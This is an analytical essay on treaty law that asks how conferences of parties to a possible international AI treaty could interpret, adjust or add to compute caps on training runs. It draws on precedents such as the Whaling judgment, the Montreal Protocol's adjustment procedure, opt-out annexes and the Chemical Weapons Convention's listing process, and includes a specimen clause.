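A state that openly opposes a decision is in a far stronger position than one that stays silent. The leading case is *Whaling in the Antarctic*, which Australia brought against Japan and the International Court of Justice decided in 2014. Japan was killing whales in the Southern Ocean under a research programme, JARPA II, and relied on an article of the 1946 whaling convention that allows governments to issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research".

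Every party to the convention has a seat on its commission. The commission can amend the Schedule, the part of the convention that contains catch limits and similar rules, by a three-quarters majority, and an amendment binds every party that does not object. It can also adopt non-binding recommendations by a simple majority. Australia argued that a series of these recommendations had nevertheless changed the meaning of the article on research, so that a government could permit the killing of whales for research only if scientists had no other way to get the information.

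The Court rejected this argument for two reasons. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of some parties, notably Japan, so they could not show an agreement between the parties. The resolutions that passed by consensus asked governments only to consider whether other methods were feasible, and did not forbid killing where other methods existed.

Greenwood (2014), in *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood*, examined the votes on the 40 resolutions that Australia cited. Ten had passed by consensus, the last in 1994. The other 30 had gone to a vote, and the results were often close, such as 24 to 20 on a resolution about research whaling and 30 to 27 on one that criticised JARPA II. Greenwood concluded that these votes showed there was no agreement. He was more willing than the Commission was four years later to accept a consensus resolution as proof of an agreement.

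He also had an objection that would apply to many AI treaties. The whaling commission could already make binding changes, but only by a three-quarters majority, and members had a right to object. These safeguards would be worthless if recommendations passed by simple majority could have much the same effect, because members who failed to win enough votes for a binding change could bring it in "through the back door". The argument is weaker if every party supports the recommendation, because then nobody needs the safeguards.

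The Court did, however, hold that parties have a duty to cooperate with the commission and should therefore give "due regard" to its recommendations about alternatives to killing whales. Japan had not properly examined whether it could do more of its research without killing them. This was one of several reasons the Court ruled against Japan, by twelve votes to four. In its climate opinion, the Court also said that cooperating in good faith includes taking account of guidance on finance and technology from conference decisions.

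A 45 to 5 vote for the hypothetical cap would therefore not establish a subsequent agreement, and the five opposing governments could keep to their own reading of the treaty. If the treaty includes a duty to cooperate, however, they might have to show that they had seriously considered the lower figure. Supporters could try to win them over with softer wording, such as that governments "should take into account" whether a run exceeds 10^25 FLOP. After the whaling judgment, a decision worded that way would probably only oblige governments to consider the threshold.

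### Where interpretation ends and amendment begins

Even an agreement among all parties counts as interpretation only if it concerns the treaty's meaning. If it changes the treaty, the rules on amendment apply, and states normally have to ratify the change. The Commission presumes that parties who agree on how to apply their treaty intend to interpret it, not to amend it. This presumption helps a conference that wants to clarify a vague term, but it does not let the conference amend the treaty by calling the change an interpretation.

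A textbook that the Commission quotes calls the line "difficult, if not impossible, to fix". States and courts usually give the parties wide latitude. For example, the ordinary meaning of the 1944 convention on civil aviation does not appear to require a charter flight to get permission to land on the way to its destination. But governments have demanded permission for so long that lawyers now generally read the convention as requiring it.

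Governments have been more reluctant to say openly that practice can change a treaty. The Commission's draft of the Vienna Convention contained an article allowing parties to modify a treaty through their later practice, but the negotiators deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many scholars believe such changes are possible anyway under customary law, but international courts have mostly avoided saying so. World Trade Organization adjudicators have also refused to treat an agreement on applying a rule as a way of creating new obligations.

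Article 39 of the Vienna Convention lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement, and the agreement does not need the same form as the original. In a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice accepted that an understanding recorded in the minutes of a river commission could bind the two countries, to the extent that they had consented to it. So in theory, if all 60 parties to an AI treaty clearly consented to be bound by a new cap, it might bind them even without a formal amendment.

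But such consent is much easier to establish between two neighbours than among 60 states, many of which cannot accept a new treaty obligation without their legislatures' approval. A government's silence at a conference is weak evidence that it meant to bypass its own parliament. If the treaty has its own amendment clause, it is even less plausible that the parties meant to change it another way, since they have already agreed on a procedure for changes.

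### How much consent do conference rules need?

Scholars have argued since at least 2000 about whether this strongly consent-based picture fits what conferences actually do. Churchill and Ulfstein (2000), in *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements*, compared conferences and their secretariats with international organisations. An organisation can have implied powers, which its founding treaty does not mention but which it needs to do its work. They argued that treaty conferences can have such powers too, even though states often choose a conference to avoid setting up a full organisation.

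The argument for implied powers works well for running the institution. If an AI treaty requires the conference to review new models, it would be strange to deny that the conference can appoint a panel of experts or sign a contract with a testing laboratory. The argument is much less convincing for lowering a cap. A conference can review a treaty without changing its numbers, and the parties can still change them by amendment. Amendment is slow, but the parties may have wanted it to be, so its slowness does not make an implied power necessary.

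*COPing with consent* (Brunnée, 2002) examines how environmental rules develop in practice. States consent to a framework treaty and then work out much of the detail in conference decisions that they never ratify, so formal consent plays a smaller role. Brunnée argues that rules also gain influence when governments help make them, come to share an understanding of the problem and see the process as legitimate.

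This helps to explain why governments often follow decisions that no court could enforce. An AI conference might get most companies to stay below a non-binding cap if officials from all the main countries had helped to design it. But thresholds matter most when this shared understanding breaks down. If one of the five objectors lets a company train a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the other parties will want to know whether that objector has broken the law, and they cannot settle this by showing that the other 55 regard the process as legitimate.

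Wiersema (2009), in *The new international law-makers?*, placed what parties do by consensus through their conferences between formal lawmaking and purely political guidance. She argued that lawyers should not treat this activity like any other non-binding declaration, because it comes from the same states that made the treaty and concerns the duties in it. It can shape what those duties require, especially when the treaty states them in general terms.

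Of these three, her view is closest to what the Court did with the 1.5°C decisions. The Commission's warning that a consensus may conceal disagreement also applies to it. Rioseco and Rao describe states that let a decision through to avoid blocking the whole negotiation, then voice their objections during or after the meeting. If courts treated every such decision as an agreement on the law, delegations would have a reason to block more of them. Rioseco and Rao half-jokingly suggest a standard disclaimer that a text "does not necessarily express agreement in substance".

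Lawyers who insist on treaty consent, as Greenwood does in his opinion, would give conference decisions a smaller role. The Commission also cites the American lawyer Sean Murphy, who contrasts the solemnity of concluding a treaty with the informality of later practice. A government ratifies a text after its officials, and often its legislature, have studied it, and they do not give the same attention to a paragraph that negotiators finish late at night.

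This is a strong argument against letting conferences rewrite limits, but a weaker one against letting them interpret the treaty. States that ratify a treaty also accept the ordinary rules for reading it, and those rules let the parties agree on what its words mean. If they all really agree, no state is imposing anything on another. Strictly requiring ratification would also make vague duties nearly useless, because every clarification would take years. It is more sensible to be strict about the evidence that each party accepted the reading and that the text can support it.

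### A ban on catastrophic risk

Suppose an AI treaty prohibits "training that poses a catastrophic risk" but sets no numerical threshold. The conference then agrees that, for the purposes of that article, training poses such a risk when it uses more than 10^25 FLOP. No delegation objects or adds a statement like Japan's, and over the next two years the parties write the figure into their national rules. One government later permits a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

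A tribunal could well find that this government has broken the treaty. The word "catastrophic" has no precise meaning, and the parties must have expected that somebody would decide which training runs it covers. Since the risks of AI change with the technology, they probably also expected the answer to change over time, and the Commission accepts that a term's meaning can evolve this way. The figure specifies what a duty that every party has ratified requires, much as the 1991 decision on biological weapons explained which agents the existing ban covered. The decision that set the figure refers to a specific article, and the parties have acted on that decision without dispute.

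The government that allowed the run could still argue that its model only steers delivery vans and could not cause a catastrophe, whatever the number of operations. The treaty prohibits training that poses a risk, so a court might presume that a run above 10^25 operations is risky but let the government rebut this with evidence. The decision could have limited this argument by stating that the parties consider every run above the figure too risky to allow, because nobody can reliably assess the risk beforehand.

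The threshold could also exempt dangerous training runs below it. If catastrophic risk "means" training with more than 10^25 FLOP, a developer could train a model for designing pathogens with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and claim that the conference had declared it legal. To avoid narrowing the ban by accident, the parties should write that the prohibition includes training above 10^25 FLOP and may also cover smaller runs.

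The number would also be difficult to update. A subsequent agreement can replace an earlier one, but all parties must agree again. If 45 parties later want to lower the figure from 10^25 to 10^24 and five refuse, 10^25 normally remains the agreed reading. The five cannot simply disown it either, because the others have legitimately relied on it. This route could therefore provide a first number quite quickly, but it offers no good way to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. For that, the treaty would need something like the adjustment power in the Montreal Protocol, which lets the parties change certain control figures for everyone.

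### A cap of 10^26 that the conference reads as 10^25

Suppose the treaty prohibits training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the conference agrees by consensus that the limit is 10^25. A company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the treaty's limit but five times the limit in the decision.

The figure 10^26 has only one meaning, so the conference cannot interpret it as 10^25. The decision would create a new obligation, because it would forbid training runs that the ratified text permits. It might serve the treaty's purpose very well, but a court can use that purpose only to choose between possible meanings of the words, not to replace them. If the treaty has an amendment clause, Greenwood's objection also applies, since the conference would be using a decision to avoid the clause's safeguards.

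The best argument that the decision binds relies on the 1.5°C goal and the charter flights. The Court preferred the lower of two figures in the Paris Agreement, and governments have accepted a reading of the aviation convention that its words hardly support. Perhaps a court would also accept a cap that all 60 parties had adopted and followed for ten years, and call the result an interpretation to avoid admitting that practice had amended the treaty. The decision is therefore likely, but not certain, to fail. However, an AI treaty with a single figure gives judges no second figure to prefer, and a long record of compliance is of little use to parties that need the new cap to work next year.

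The decision would still have some use, because the treaty cap is only a maximum and every government is free to set a stricter limit at home. If all the parties with large data centres did so, developers would have no obvious place to go to avoid it. But a government that later changed its mind could return to 10^26 without breaking the treaty, and would be most tempted to when its own companies had fallen behind.

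Governments that cannot lower the threshold may try to change what counts toward it. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a company uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on text that another model generated with 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If only the new model's training counts, the run is well below the threshold. If the conference agrees that "training" includes the computation used to produce the data, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the run is illegal. A court could accept this as interpretation if the treaty does not define training, because engineers use the word in both narrower and broader senses. A court would find it much harder to accept under the MIRI draft, whose definition of a training run does not cover generating text, so the parties would again have to change the treaty.

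## Giving the conference power to set binding numbers

Negotiators can avoid most of these arguments over interpretation by stating in the treaty that the conference may change the number. The best-known clause of this kind is Article 2(9) of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The parties used the clause at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018 to change how much of these chemicals they could produce and consume, and no government had to ratify the changes.

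### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its limits

The Protocol limits each party's "calculated level" of production and consumption for each group of chemicals. A government calculates this level by multiplying the tonnes of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which compares its damage with that of CFC-11, once a common refrigerant. CFC-11 has a potential of 1 and HCFC-22, used in air conditioners, has 0.055, so 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 count the same as 55 tonnes of CFC-11.

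Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (NUS Centre for International Law, 1987) lets the parties adjust the weight given to each substance as well as the size and timing of the cuts. The parties therefore follow the same procedure to change how substances are counted as they do to change the limits. An AI treaty needs the same rule to prevent an evaluator from changing a duty by revising a test.

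The parties must base any adjustment on an assessment by expert panels, which they commission at least every four years. The secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must "make every effort to reach agreement by consensus" and may vote only as a last resort. To pass, the proposal then needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that get extra time under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records as its depositary, notifies the parties of the change. Unless the decision sets another date, the change binds all parties six months later, including those that voted against it.

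Many environmental treaties let a party opt out of changes to technical annexes. Scott (2018), in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, found no other environmental agreement that lets a majority bind the rest in this way with no chance to opt out.

The 1987 voting rule, which appears in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, favoured the largest users of the chemicals by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The parties later replaced this requirement with the double majority, which protects developing and developed countries as groups. In an AI treaty, the choice between such rules could decide the vote. Suppose that eight of the 60 parties host large AI data centres. Five of the eight, with 60 percent of the parties' AI computing capacity, object to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and ten other parties, none with large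 data centres, abstain.

| Voting rule | Count | Does the cap pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of those voting | 45 to 5 | Yes |
| Two thirds, representing at least half of all AI computing capacity | 45 to 5, but the 45 have at most 40 percent of capacity | No |
| Two thirds, with a majority of the eight hosts and of the other 52 parties | 3 to 5 among the hosts, 42 to 0 among the others | No |
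| The same, with a looser definition that makes 20 parties hosts | 15 to 5 among the hosts, 30 to 0 among the others | Yes |

A double majority therefore depends heavily on who belongs to each group. If the treaty lists the hosts by name, the list will be out of date as soon as companies build large data centres elsewhere. If it uses a criterion, such as the number of advanced chips in a country, governments will argue about the count.

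There is little evidence on what happens when a majority outvotes a major producer. *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (Gehring, 2007) reports that every adjustment up to 2007 passed by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have made reluctant governments more willing to compromise, but nobody has shown that they would have obeyed a limit they had voted against.

### The faster HCFC phase-out of 2007

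HCFCs replaced the more harmful CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, but they still damage the ozone layer. Before 2007, the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop using them by 2030 and developing countries by 2040. IISD (2008), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, reports that growing production in developing countries was linked to unintended incentives from a Kyoto Protocol scheme that funded emission cuts in poorer countries.

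The United States submitted a proposal on 14 March 2007, three days before the six-month deadline. The proposal asked for a phase-out ten years earlier, intermediate cuts, an earlier baseline and priority for the most damaging HCFCs, according to *Montreal Protocol Amendments*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other agencies. The parties could deal with this as an adjustment because HCFCs were already subject to limits, as EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2007) pointed out. There were five other proposals, including a joint one from Argentina and Brazil.

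Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) describes the Montreal negotiations day by day. The Protocol's technology panel recommended a faster phase-out. Kuwait called it unrealistic because Asian cities were growing quickly and lacked alternatives, and Japan argued that measures such as controlling leaks would achieve as much. Argentina and Brazil wanted a legal link between the new limits and funding for developing countries. From Tuesday, a smaller group negotiated in private and reached a compromise early on Friday evening.

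Part of the compromise concerned the baseline, the level from which developing countries would measure their cuts. The United States had suggested 2008 and 2009, but the parties agreed on the average of 2009 and 2010. For a country whose consumption grows by 10 percent a year, the later baseline makes the allowance 10 percent larger. In return, developing countries accepted deeper cuts.

| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
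|---|---|---|
| Previous end date | 2030 | 2040 |
| New end date | 2020 | 2030 |
| Intermediate limits | Cuts of 75% by 2010 and 90% by 2015 | Freeze in 2013; cuts of 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025 |
| Allowance for servicing existing equipment | 0.5% a year until 2030 | 2.5% a year on average until 2040 |

China, the largest producer and user, joined the consensus after "long and difficult negotiations", according to IGSD, an environmental advocacy institute. The Chinese delegate spoke of the economic difficulties but committed his country to the targets.

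The parties recorded the bargain in two texts. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (2007) contains the new legal limits, which replaced whole paragraphs in Articles 2F and 5 of the Protocol. The adjustment power therefore extends to the text of the articles, and the parties used it to add intermediate cuts as well as to change dates. The promise of "stable and sufficient" funding appears only in the accompanying decision, UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*. The American idea of dealing with the most damaging HCFCs first also appears only there, as a funding priority rather than a separate limit. Article 2(9) makes adjustments binding but does not cover contributions to a fund, so developing countries had a weaker legal claim to the money than other parties had to the cuts. A state that accepts a lower AI cap in exchange for access to safe models or computing power would face the same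 problem, unless the treaty also obliges the other side to provide them.

The United Nations' *Proposition de corrections d'ajustements au protocole susmentionné* (2009) records that the depositary notified the parties on 14 November 2007. The new limits took effect on 14 May 2008, exactly 14 months after the American proposal. That was quick for a treaty with 191 parties, but it would be slow for an AI cap. With algorithmic progress of 3x to 6x a year, a cap that was right when a government proposed it would be 3.6 to 8 times too high 14 months later.

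The faster schedule presumably did not bind all parties immediately. The HCFC limits had entered the Protocol through an amendment adopted in 1992, which 178 of the 191 parties had ratified by the time of the meeting. The other 13 had no HCFC limits to adjust until they accepted the amendment.

### Why new substances need an amendment

Under Article 2(10), the parties cannot add a chemical by adjustment. They must use the amendment procedure of the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, as they did for HFCs in 2016 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2024). The 1987 text also provided that a decision on a new substance would "become effective" after a two-thirds vote, which might have suggested that ratification was unnecessary, but the current text no longer contains that sentence.

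The distinction protects governments from surprises. A state that ratifies limits on listed chemicals can find out which of its factories use them and estimate the cost if the limits fall to zero. It could not estimate that cost if the other parties could add chemicals later. Gehring explains the acceptance of Article 2(9) similarly. Negotiators knew the chemicals well and expected them to disappear in the foreseeable future, so an adjustment would mainly affect how soon that happened.

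In an AI treaty, lowering an existing cap on training would be comparable to speeding up a phase-out. A limit on how fast models run, a register of chips or a ban on research into better algorithms would be closer to adding a new substance, because each would impose a different duty and might affect different companies. But lowering the cap would be a somewhat bigger change than the comparison suggests. A faster HCFC phase-out mostly affected firms that already had limits, while lowering a cap from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP would restrict many developers that the original cap didn't affect, including universities. Nobody has agreed how low the cap should go.

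### What the climate treaties leave to their conferences

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave its conference less power over numbers. It listed national emission targets in Annex B, and changing one required an amendment and the written consent of the country concerned. When the parties agreed in 2006 to add a target for Belarus, they had to adopt an amendment, which the depositary announced in the United Nations' *Adoption of an Amendment to Annex B of the Protocol* (2007).

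Article 18 of the Kyoto Protocol required the conference to approve procedures for countries that failed to comply, but any procedures "entailing binding consequences" had to be adopted by amendment. In 2005 the conference adopted the procedures by decision instead. For each tonne by which a country exceeded its target, it was to lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period. Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment to make the consequences binding, but the parties never adopted one. A compliance committee could therefore announce the deduction, but the country could argue that it had no legal duty to accept it.

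If an AI treaty lets the conference set a cap but requires an amendment before a breach can have binding consequences, a party might exceed the cap, admit it and face nothing worse than criticism. The cap would still be legally binding, and other states could invoke the general rules on breach of treaty, but those rules are much harder to use than a penalty agreed beforehand.

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each party choose its own emission target, so its conference has no national limits to adjust. But Article 13 requires parties to report regularly on their emissions and progress, and requires the conference to adopt common rules for these reports. At Katowice in 2018, the parties agreed that the first reports would be due by the end of 2024 and settled which methods to use. Like the decisions on national climate plans that the International Court of Justice cited, these rules add detail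 to a duty that the parties had already accepted by ratifying the agreement.

One of the Katowice rules would suit AI tests well. To add up different greenhouse gases, parties must use the weights in the fifth assessment report of the UN's climate panel, or those in a later report if the conference agrees. The fifth report counts a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas the fourth counted it as 25. A new figure from the panel does not change the parties' duties until the conference adopts it. An AI treaty could likewise refer to a named version of a test and let the conference approve a later one.

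The wording of both the treaty and the conference's rules matters. At the 2007 ozone meeting, the American delegation insisted that earlier decisions "urging" parties to report did not create obligations. To make a rule on large training runs binding, the treaty should say that each party "shall report in accordance with the rules adopted by the conference", and the rules should also use "shall". Governments would probably be more willing to give the conference broad power over reporting than over a prohibition, because a mistaken reporting threshold creates some paperwork for companies, while a mistaken cap can stop a project.

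### What an AI clause has to state

A government should be able to work out before ratification the strictest duty that the conference could impose on it. The clause therefore has to identify the number and its permitted range, the source of technical advice, the vote, the date of effect and the rules for counting. A short version for a compute cap might read:

> 1. No party shall permit a training run above 10^25 FLOP.
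>
> 2. The conference may replace this figure with another between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. It may do so no more than once in twelve months, and by no more than a factor of ten.
>
> 3. The conference shall act on the basis of a published assessment by the Technical Panel. The secretariat shall send the assessment and the proposal to all parties at least 60 days before the meeting.
>
> 4. The parties shall make every effort to reach consensus. If they cannot, the conference may decide by three quarters of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the parties in Annex 1 and a majority of the others.
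>
> 5. The decision binds all parties 90 days after the depositary notifies them of it. It does not apply to a run that began lawfully before that date and ends within six months of it.
>
> 6. The counting rules in Annex 2 are part of the figure. The conference may change them only under paragraphs 3 to 5, and no change may prohibit a run that totals less than 10^23 FLOP under the original rules.
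>
> 7. The conference may not use this article to create other duties. A decision outside the limits of this article has no effect, and the previous figure continues to apply.

The Montreal Protocol has no equivalent of the range in paragraph 2, because its parties wanted to eliminate the chemicals. An AI cap needs a floor if governments disagree about how far it should fall. The limit of a factor of ten a year would let the cap keep up with normal algorithmic progress of 3x to 6x a year, but not with a major invention. If another advance as large as the transformer (7.2x) came on top of a year of progress at 3x, the cap would have to fall by a factor of about 22, which would take the conference more than a year. An emergency power, such as the one in the MIRI draft, could close this gap but would need strict limits.

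Paragraphs 3 and 5 allow about five months between a proposal and its taking effect. In that time, a correct figure would become 1.6 times too high if progress runs at 3x a year, and 2.1 times too high at 6x. Five months is much better than 14, but some parliaments cannot change national law in 90 days. Giving them a year would make compliance easier but the cap less accurate. The six-month limit on unfinished runs stops developers from starting a two-year run on the day before a cut.

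The Technical Panel only advises. Gehring argues that shared assessments still influence governments, since a delegation can hardly oppose a limit for lack of substitutes once a joint panel has found that substitutes exist. An AI panel could have similar influence by measuring how much computation developers now need to match an older model. It would have less influence over judgments of how dangerous that model is, because specialists disagree and no measurement settles the question.

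Paragraph 6 prevents the conference from getting around its own floor. Without it, the conference could ban small models without changing the cap, by counting the computation used to produce their training data. For an evaluation threshold, Annex 2 would specify the test version and the testing conditions.

### A number that changes without a decision

A treaty can also set its future numbers from the start. The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to cut CFCs by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by 50 percent from mid-1998. The second cut would apply unless two thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise, so governments that wanted to stop it needed to win that vote.

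Writing a schedule of future caps into the treaty can matter more than the size of the majority. Suppose an AI treaty starts with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and divides it by three every January until it reaches 10^23. Under the specimen clause, the five objectors can keep the old cap if they control enough votes in the host group, but with a schedule the cap falls anyway. The objectors also have less reason to complain about consent, because their legislatures saw every future figure before ratification.

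But a schedule relies on a forecast of algorithmic progress. After three years the cap would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If algorithms had improved by a factor of 6 a year, the cap would be eight times too high. If they had improved by a factor of only 1.8 a year, the low end of one published estimate, the cap would be 4.6 times too low and would prohibit models the negotiators had meant to allow. A formula could instead divide the cap by the measured rate of progress, but then the people who measure progress would in effect set the cap, and published estimates vary widely.

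The ozone parties combined a schedule with the power to adjust it. The original schedule would have halved CFC production in developed countries in mid-1998. As knowledge improved, the parties brought the end of that production forward to the start of 1996, apart from some exempted uses. The same combination looks sensible for an AI cap, because the cap would keep falling roughly in line with technology even if the conference could not agree on a correction. But a state with a large AI industry would have to accept that fall when it joined, and might decide not to join.

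### Is advance consent a blank cheque?

Critics of delegation object that a government cannot meaningfully consent to a number that nobody has chosen yet. Gehring's history gives them some support, because Article 2(9) was acceptable on the grounds that the chemicals were known and the end was foreseeable, and those reasons hardly apply to AI. He also suggested that the procedure "might have pushed the simplification" of treaty amendment too far, since he could find no other treaty that had copied it. Scott still called the procedure unique eleven years later.

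The range in the specimen clause is only a partial answer. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. If cost rises in proportion to computation, a cap of 10^23 would affect projects costing as little as about 100,000 dollars. A legislature that approves the clause expecting it to affect only a few giant companies has therefore approved a much broader power. Still, the legislature can see the lower figure and ask for a higher floor, which it could not do if the treaty let the conference take "all necessary measures".

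Regular review offers some further protection. The clause could make a lower cap expire after three years unless the conference renews it on the basis of a new assessment. This would help a government that thinks a cut was a mistake, but it would also let a minority end a necessary limit by blocking renewal. Requiring review without automatic expiry would be safer.

A party that cannot accept a decision can leave. The Montreal Protocol allows withdrawal with a year's notice, once a party has been subject to the first limits for four years. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the depositary informs the parties, so an outvoted party that gave notice immediately would still have to comply for about half a year. AI negotiators could make the two periods equal, so that an outvoted party could leave before a new cap applied to it. The right to withdraw also puts pressure on the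 majority, because if a major AI power left over a cut to 10^24, its companies could train models of any size, and the other parties would have been better off keeping the old cap.

Supporters of delegation can also argue from fairness, since Gehring observes that governments tend to agree on fairer rules when they do not yet know which cases the rules will decide. Negotiators could therefore settle the criteria for lowering a cap before anyone proposes a particular cut. This works less well for AI than for many environmental rules, because everyone already knows which countries have the leading developers.

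Scott concludes that such procedures largely preserve state consent, even if states give it only at ratification. This conclusion is persuasive for a clause with a single number, a floor and a limit on each step, but much less so for an open-ended power.

### When the conference exceeds its power

In 1994, the conference of the Basel Convention decided to ban exports of hazardous waste from the rich countries of the OECD to other states. The convention allowed these exports under a licensing system. Scott reports that parties doubted whether the conference could change their obligations on its own, so it adopted the ban again a year later as an amendment, which entered into force only in 2019.

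A decision that exceeds the conference's power does not bind parties under the enabling clause, though it might still help to interpret a vague duty. But unless the treaty names a court or tribunal, there may be no one with the authority to declare the decision invalid. In a 1962 opinion on UN expenses, the International Court of Justice presumed that a UN body acts within its powers when its action serves one of the organisation's purposes. A party that objects to a conference decision may face a similar presumption.

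Measures taken under an invalid act can still stand. In 1960 the Court advised that the UN's shipping organisation had breached its own treaty when it elected its safety committee, because it passed over Liberia and Panama although they were among the largest ship-owning nations. The organisation elected a new committee and confirmed the old one's work. Governments also sometimes accept a decision that exceeds a conference's powers. In 1986, the conference of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, created quotas for limited trade in leopards and certain other strictly protected species. In Scott's view, this was in practice an informal amendment, or at least a very particular reading of the treaty.

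For AI, such uncertainty could lead to disputes over whether a training run was legal. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the conference votes to lower it to 5 × 10^22, below the floor of 10^23. A company then trains a model with 2 × 10^23. Under paragraph 7 of the specimen clause, the run is legal because the old cap still applies. Without that paragraph, other governments could argue that the decision took effect as far as the conference's power allowed, which would lower the cap to 10^23 and make the run illegal.

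More often, the parties will disagree about whether a decision was valid, for instance because the panel's assessment reached them late. A treaty could have arbitrators settle such disputes within 60 days, but it must also specify which cap applies in the meantime. If a complaint suspends the new cap, any party can give its companies two more months of training by objecting. But a company may have to leave thousands of chips idle under a decision later found invalid if the new cap applies at once. A delay costs money, but a dangerous model may be impossible to recall, so the lower cap should normally apply until the arbitrators decide.

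## Changing an annex unless a state objects

An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds even the parties that voted against it, a rule governments have rarely accepted in other treaties. They have been much more willing to accept the opt-out procedure, or tacit acceptance, under which a party can avoid being bound by a change to an annex if it objects in time.

Shipping treaties show why the procedure became popular. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment needed express acceptance from two thirds of the parties. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. Under the shipping conventions of the 1970s, a government that does not respond is treated as having accepted the amendment.

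The procedure normally covers only annexes and appendices, so drafters who want to use it for a compute cap should put the figure in an annex, together with the rules for counting FLOP. Scott notes that the 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury is unusual in letting the parties add a whole new annex by this procedure.

### What an objection does under four treaties

MARPOL limits pollution from ships, and CITES regulates trade in endangered species. The Stockholm Convention restricts persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that remain in the environment for years and build up in living things. The whaling convention's Schedule contains its catch limits.

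| Treaty | Majority to adopt | Time to object | Effect of an objection | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL, annexes | Two thirds of parties present and voting | At least 10 months for a collective veto; until entry into force for an individual exemption | Exempts the objector. Objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, stop the change for everyone | 6 months after the veto period, so at least 16 months after adoption |
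| CITES, Appendices I and II | Two thirds of parties present and voting | 90 days after the meeting | The objector counts as a non-party for trade in that species | 90 days after the meeting |
| Stockholm Convention, Annexes A, B and C | Three quarters of parties present and voting, if consensus fails | One year from the depositary's notice | Exempts the objector | One year after the notice, except for parties that chose to opt in to each change |
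| Whaling convention, Schedule | Three quarters of members voting | 90 days from the notice, and at least 90 more if any government objects | Exempts the objector until it withdraws the objection | 90 days after the notice, or at least 180 if any government objects |

Changes to MARPOL usually take effect without dispute. A committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, set 1 April 2014 as the deadline for objections to new rules on inspecting oil tankers. None had arrived by then, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)*, and the rules took effect on 1 October. Article 16 of MARPOL, in the University of Oslo's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), also lets a government that needs its parliament's approval declare, at any time before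 a change takes effect, that the change will bind it only once it has expressly approved.

CITES is faster than MARPOL. LexMea's *CITES Convention* (1973) requires a party to submit a proposal at least 150 days before the meeting, and the change takes effect 90 days after the meeting. If algorithmic progress is 3x to 6x a year, a compute cap that was correct when proposed would be 2.1 to 3.2 times too high when it took effect on this timetable. MARPOL requires six months' notice of a proposal and at least 16 months between adoption and entry into force, so the same cap would be 7.5 to 27 times too high. But CITES conferences take place only about every three years, so waiting for the next one can take far longer than the objection period unless the parties use the postal vote that the treaty allows between meetings.

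Under the Stockholm Convention, changes to the lists of restricted chemicals bind a state unless it objects, but a state can declare when it joins that no change will bind it until it ratifies that change. China, India and Australia, among others, made this declaration. In 2009 the conference added nine chemicals, and the restrictions took effect for most parties on 26 August 2010, but for China only on 26 March 2014. That 43-month delay may be tolerable for an old pesticide, but if algorithmic progress is 3x a year, a compute cap would be about 50 times too high by the end of it.

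Under the whaling convention, a single objection gives every other government at least 90 more days to decide whether to object as well. Governments can therefore find out which competitors will be exempt before they have to accept a limit. In 1982 the whaling commission set all commercial catch limits to zero, to take effect a few years later, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Norway has kept its objection and still hunts minke whales commercially.

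### The Chemical Weapons Convention sends objections to the conference

No party can exempt itself from a change to the lists of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article XV, an objection only moves the decision to another body:

1. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General of the organisation that carries out inspections, who has 60 days to assess the consequences.
2. The organisation's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
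3. The parties have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
4. If one party objects, the conference decides at its next session. It tries for consensus, but can adopt the change by two thirds of those present and voting.
5. The change binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of its approval, unless the Council recommends or the conference chooses a different period.

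The parties first used this procedure to add chemicals after an attack in Salisbury, England. In March 2018, attackers there tried to kill a former Russian spy with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists. The convention's schedules, which list the chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection, did not include any Novichoks.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichoks |
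| 30 November 2018 | Russia proposes a list of its own |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the three countries' proposal |
| April 2019 | Russia objects, so the proposal goes to the conference |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts that proposal and a revised version of Russia's, both by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the parties |
| 7 June 2020 | Four new entries take effect for all parties |

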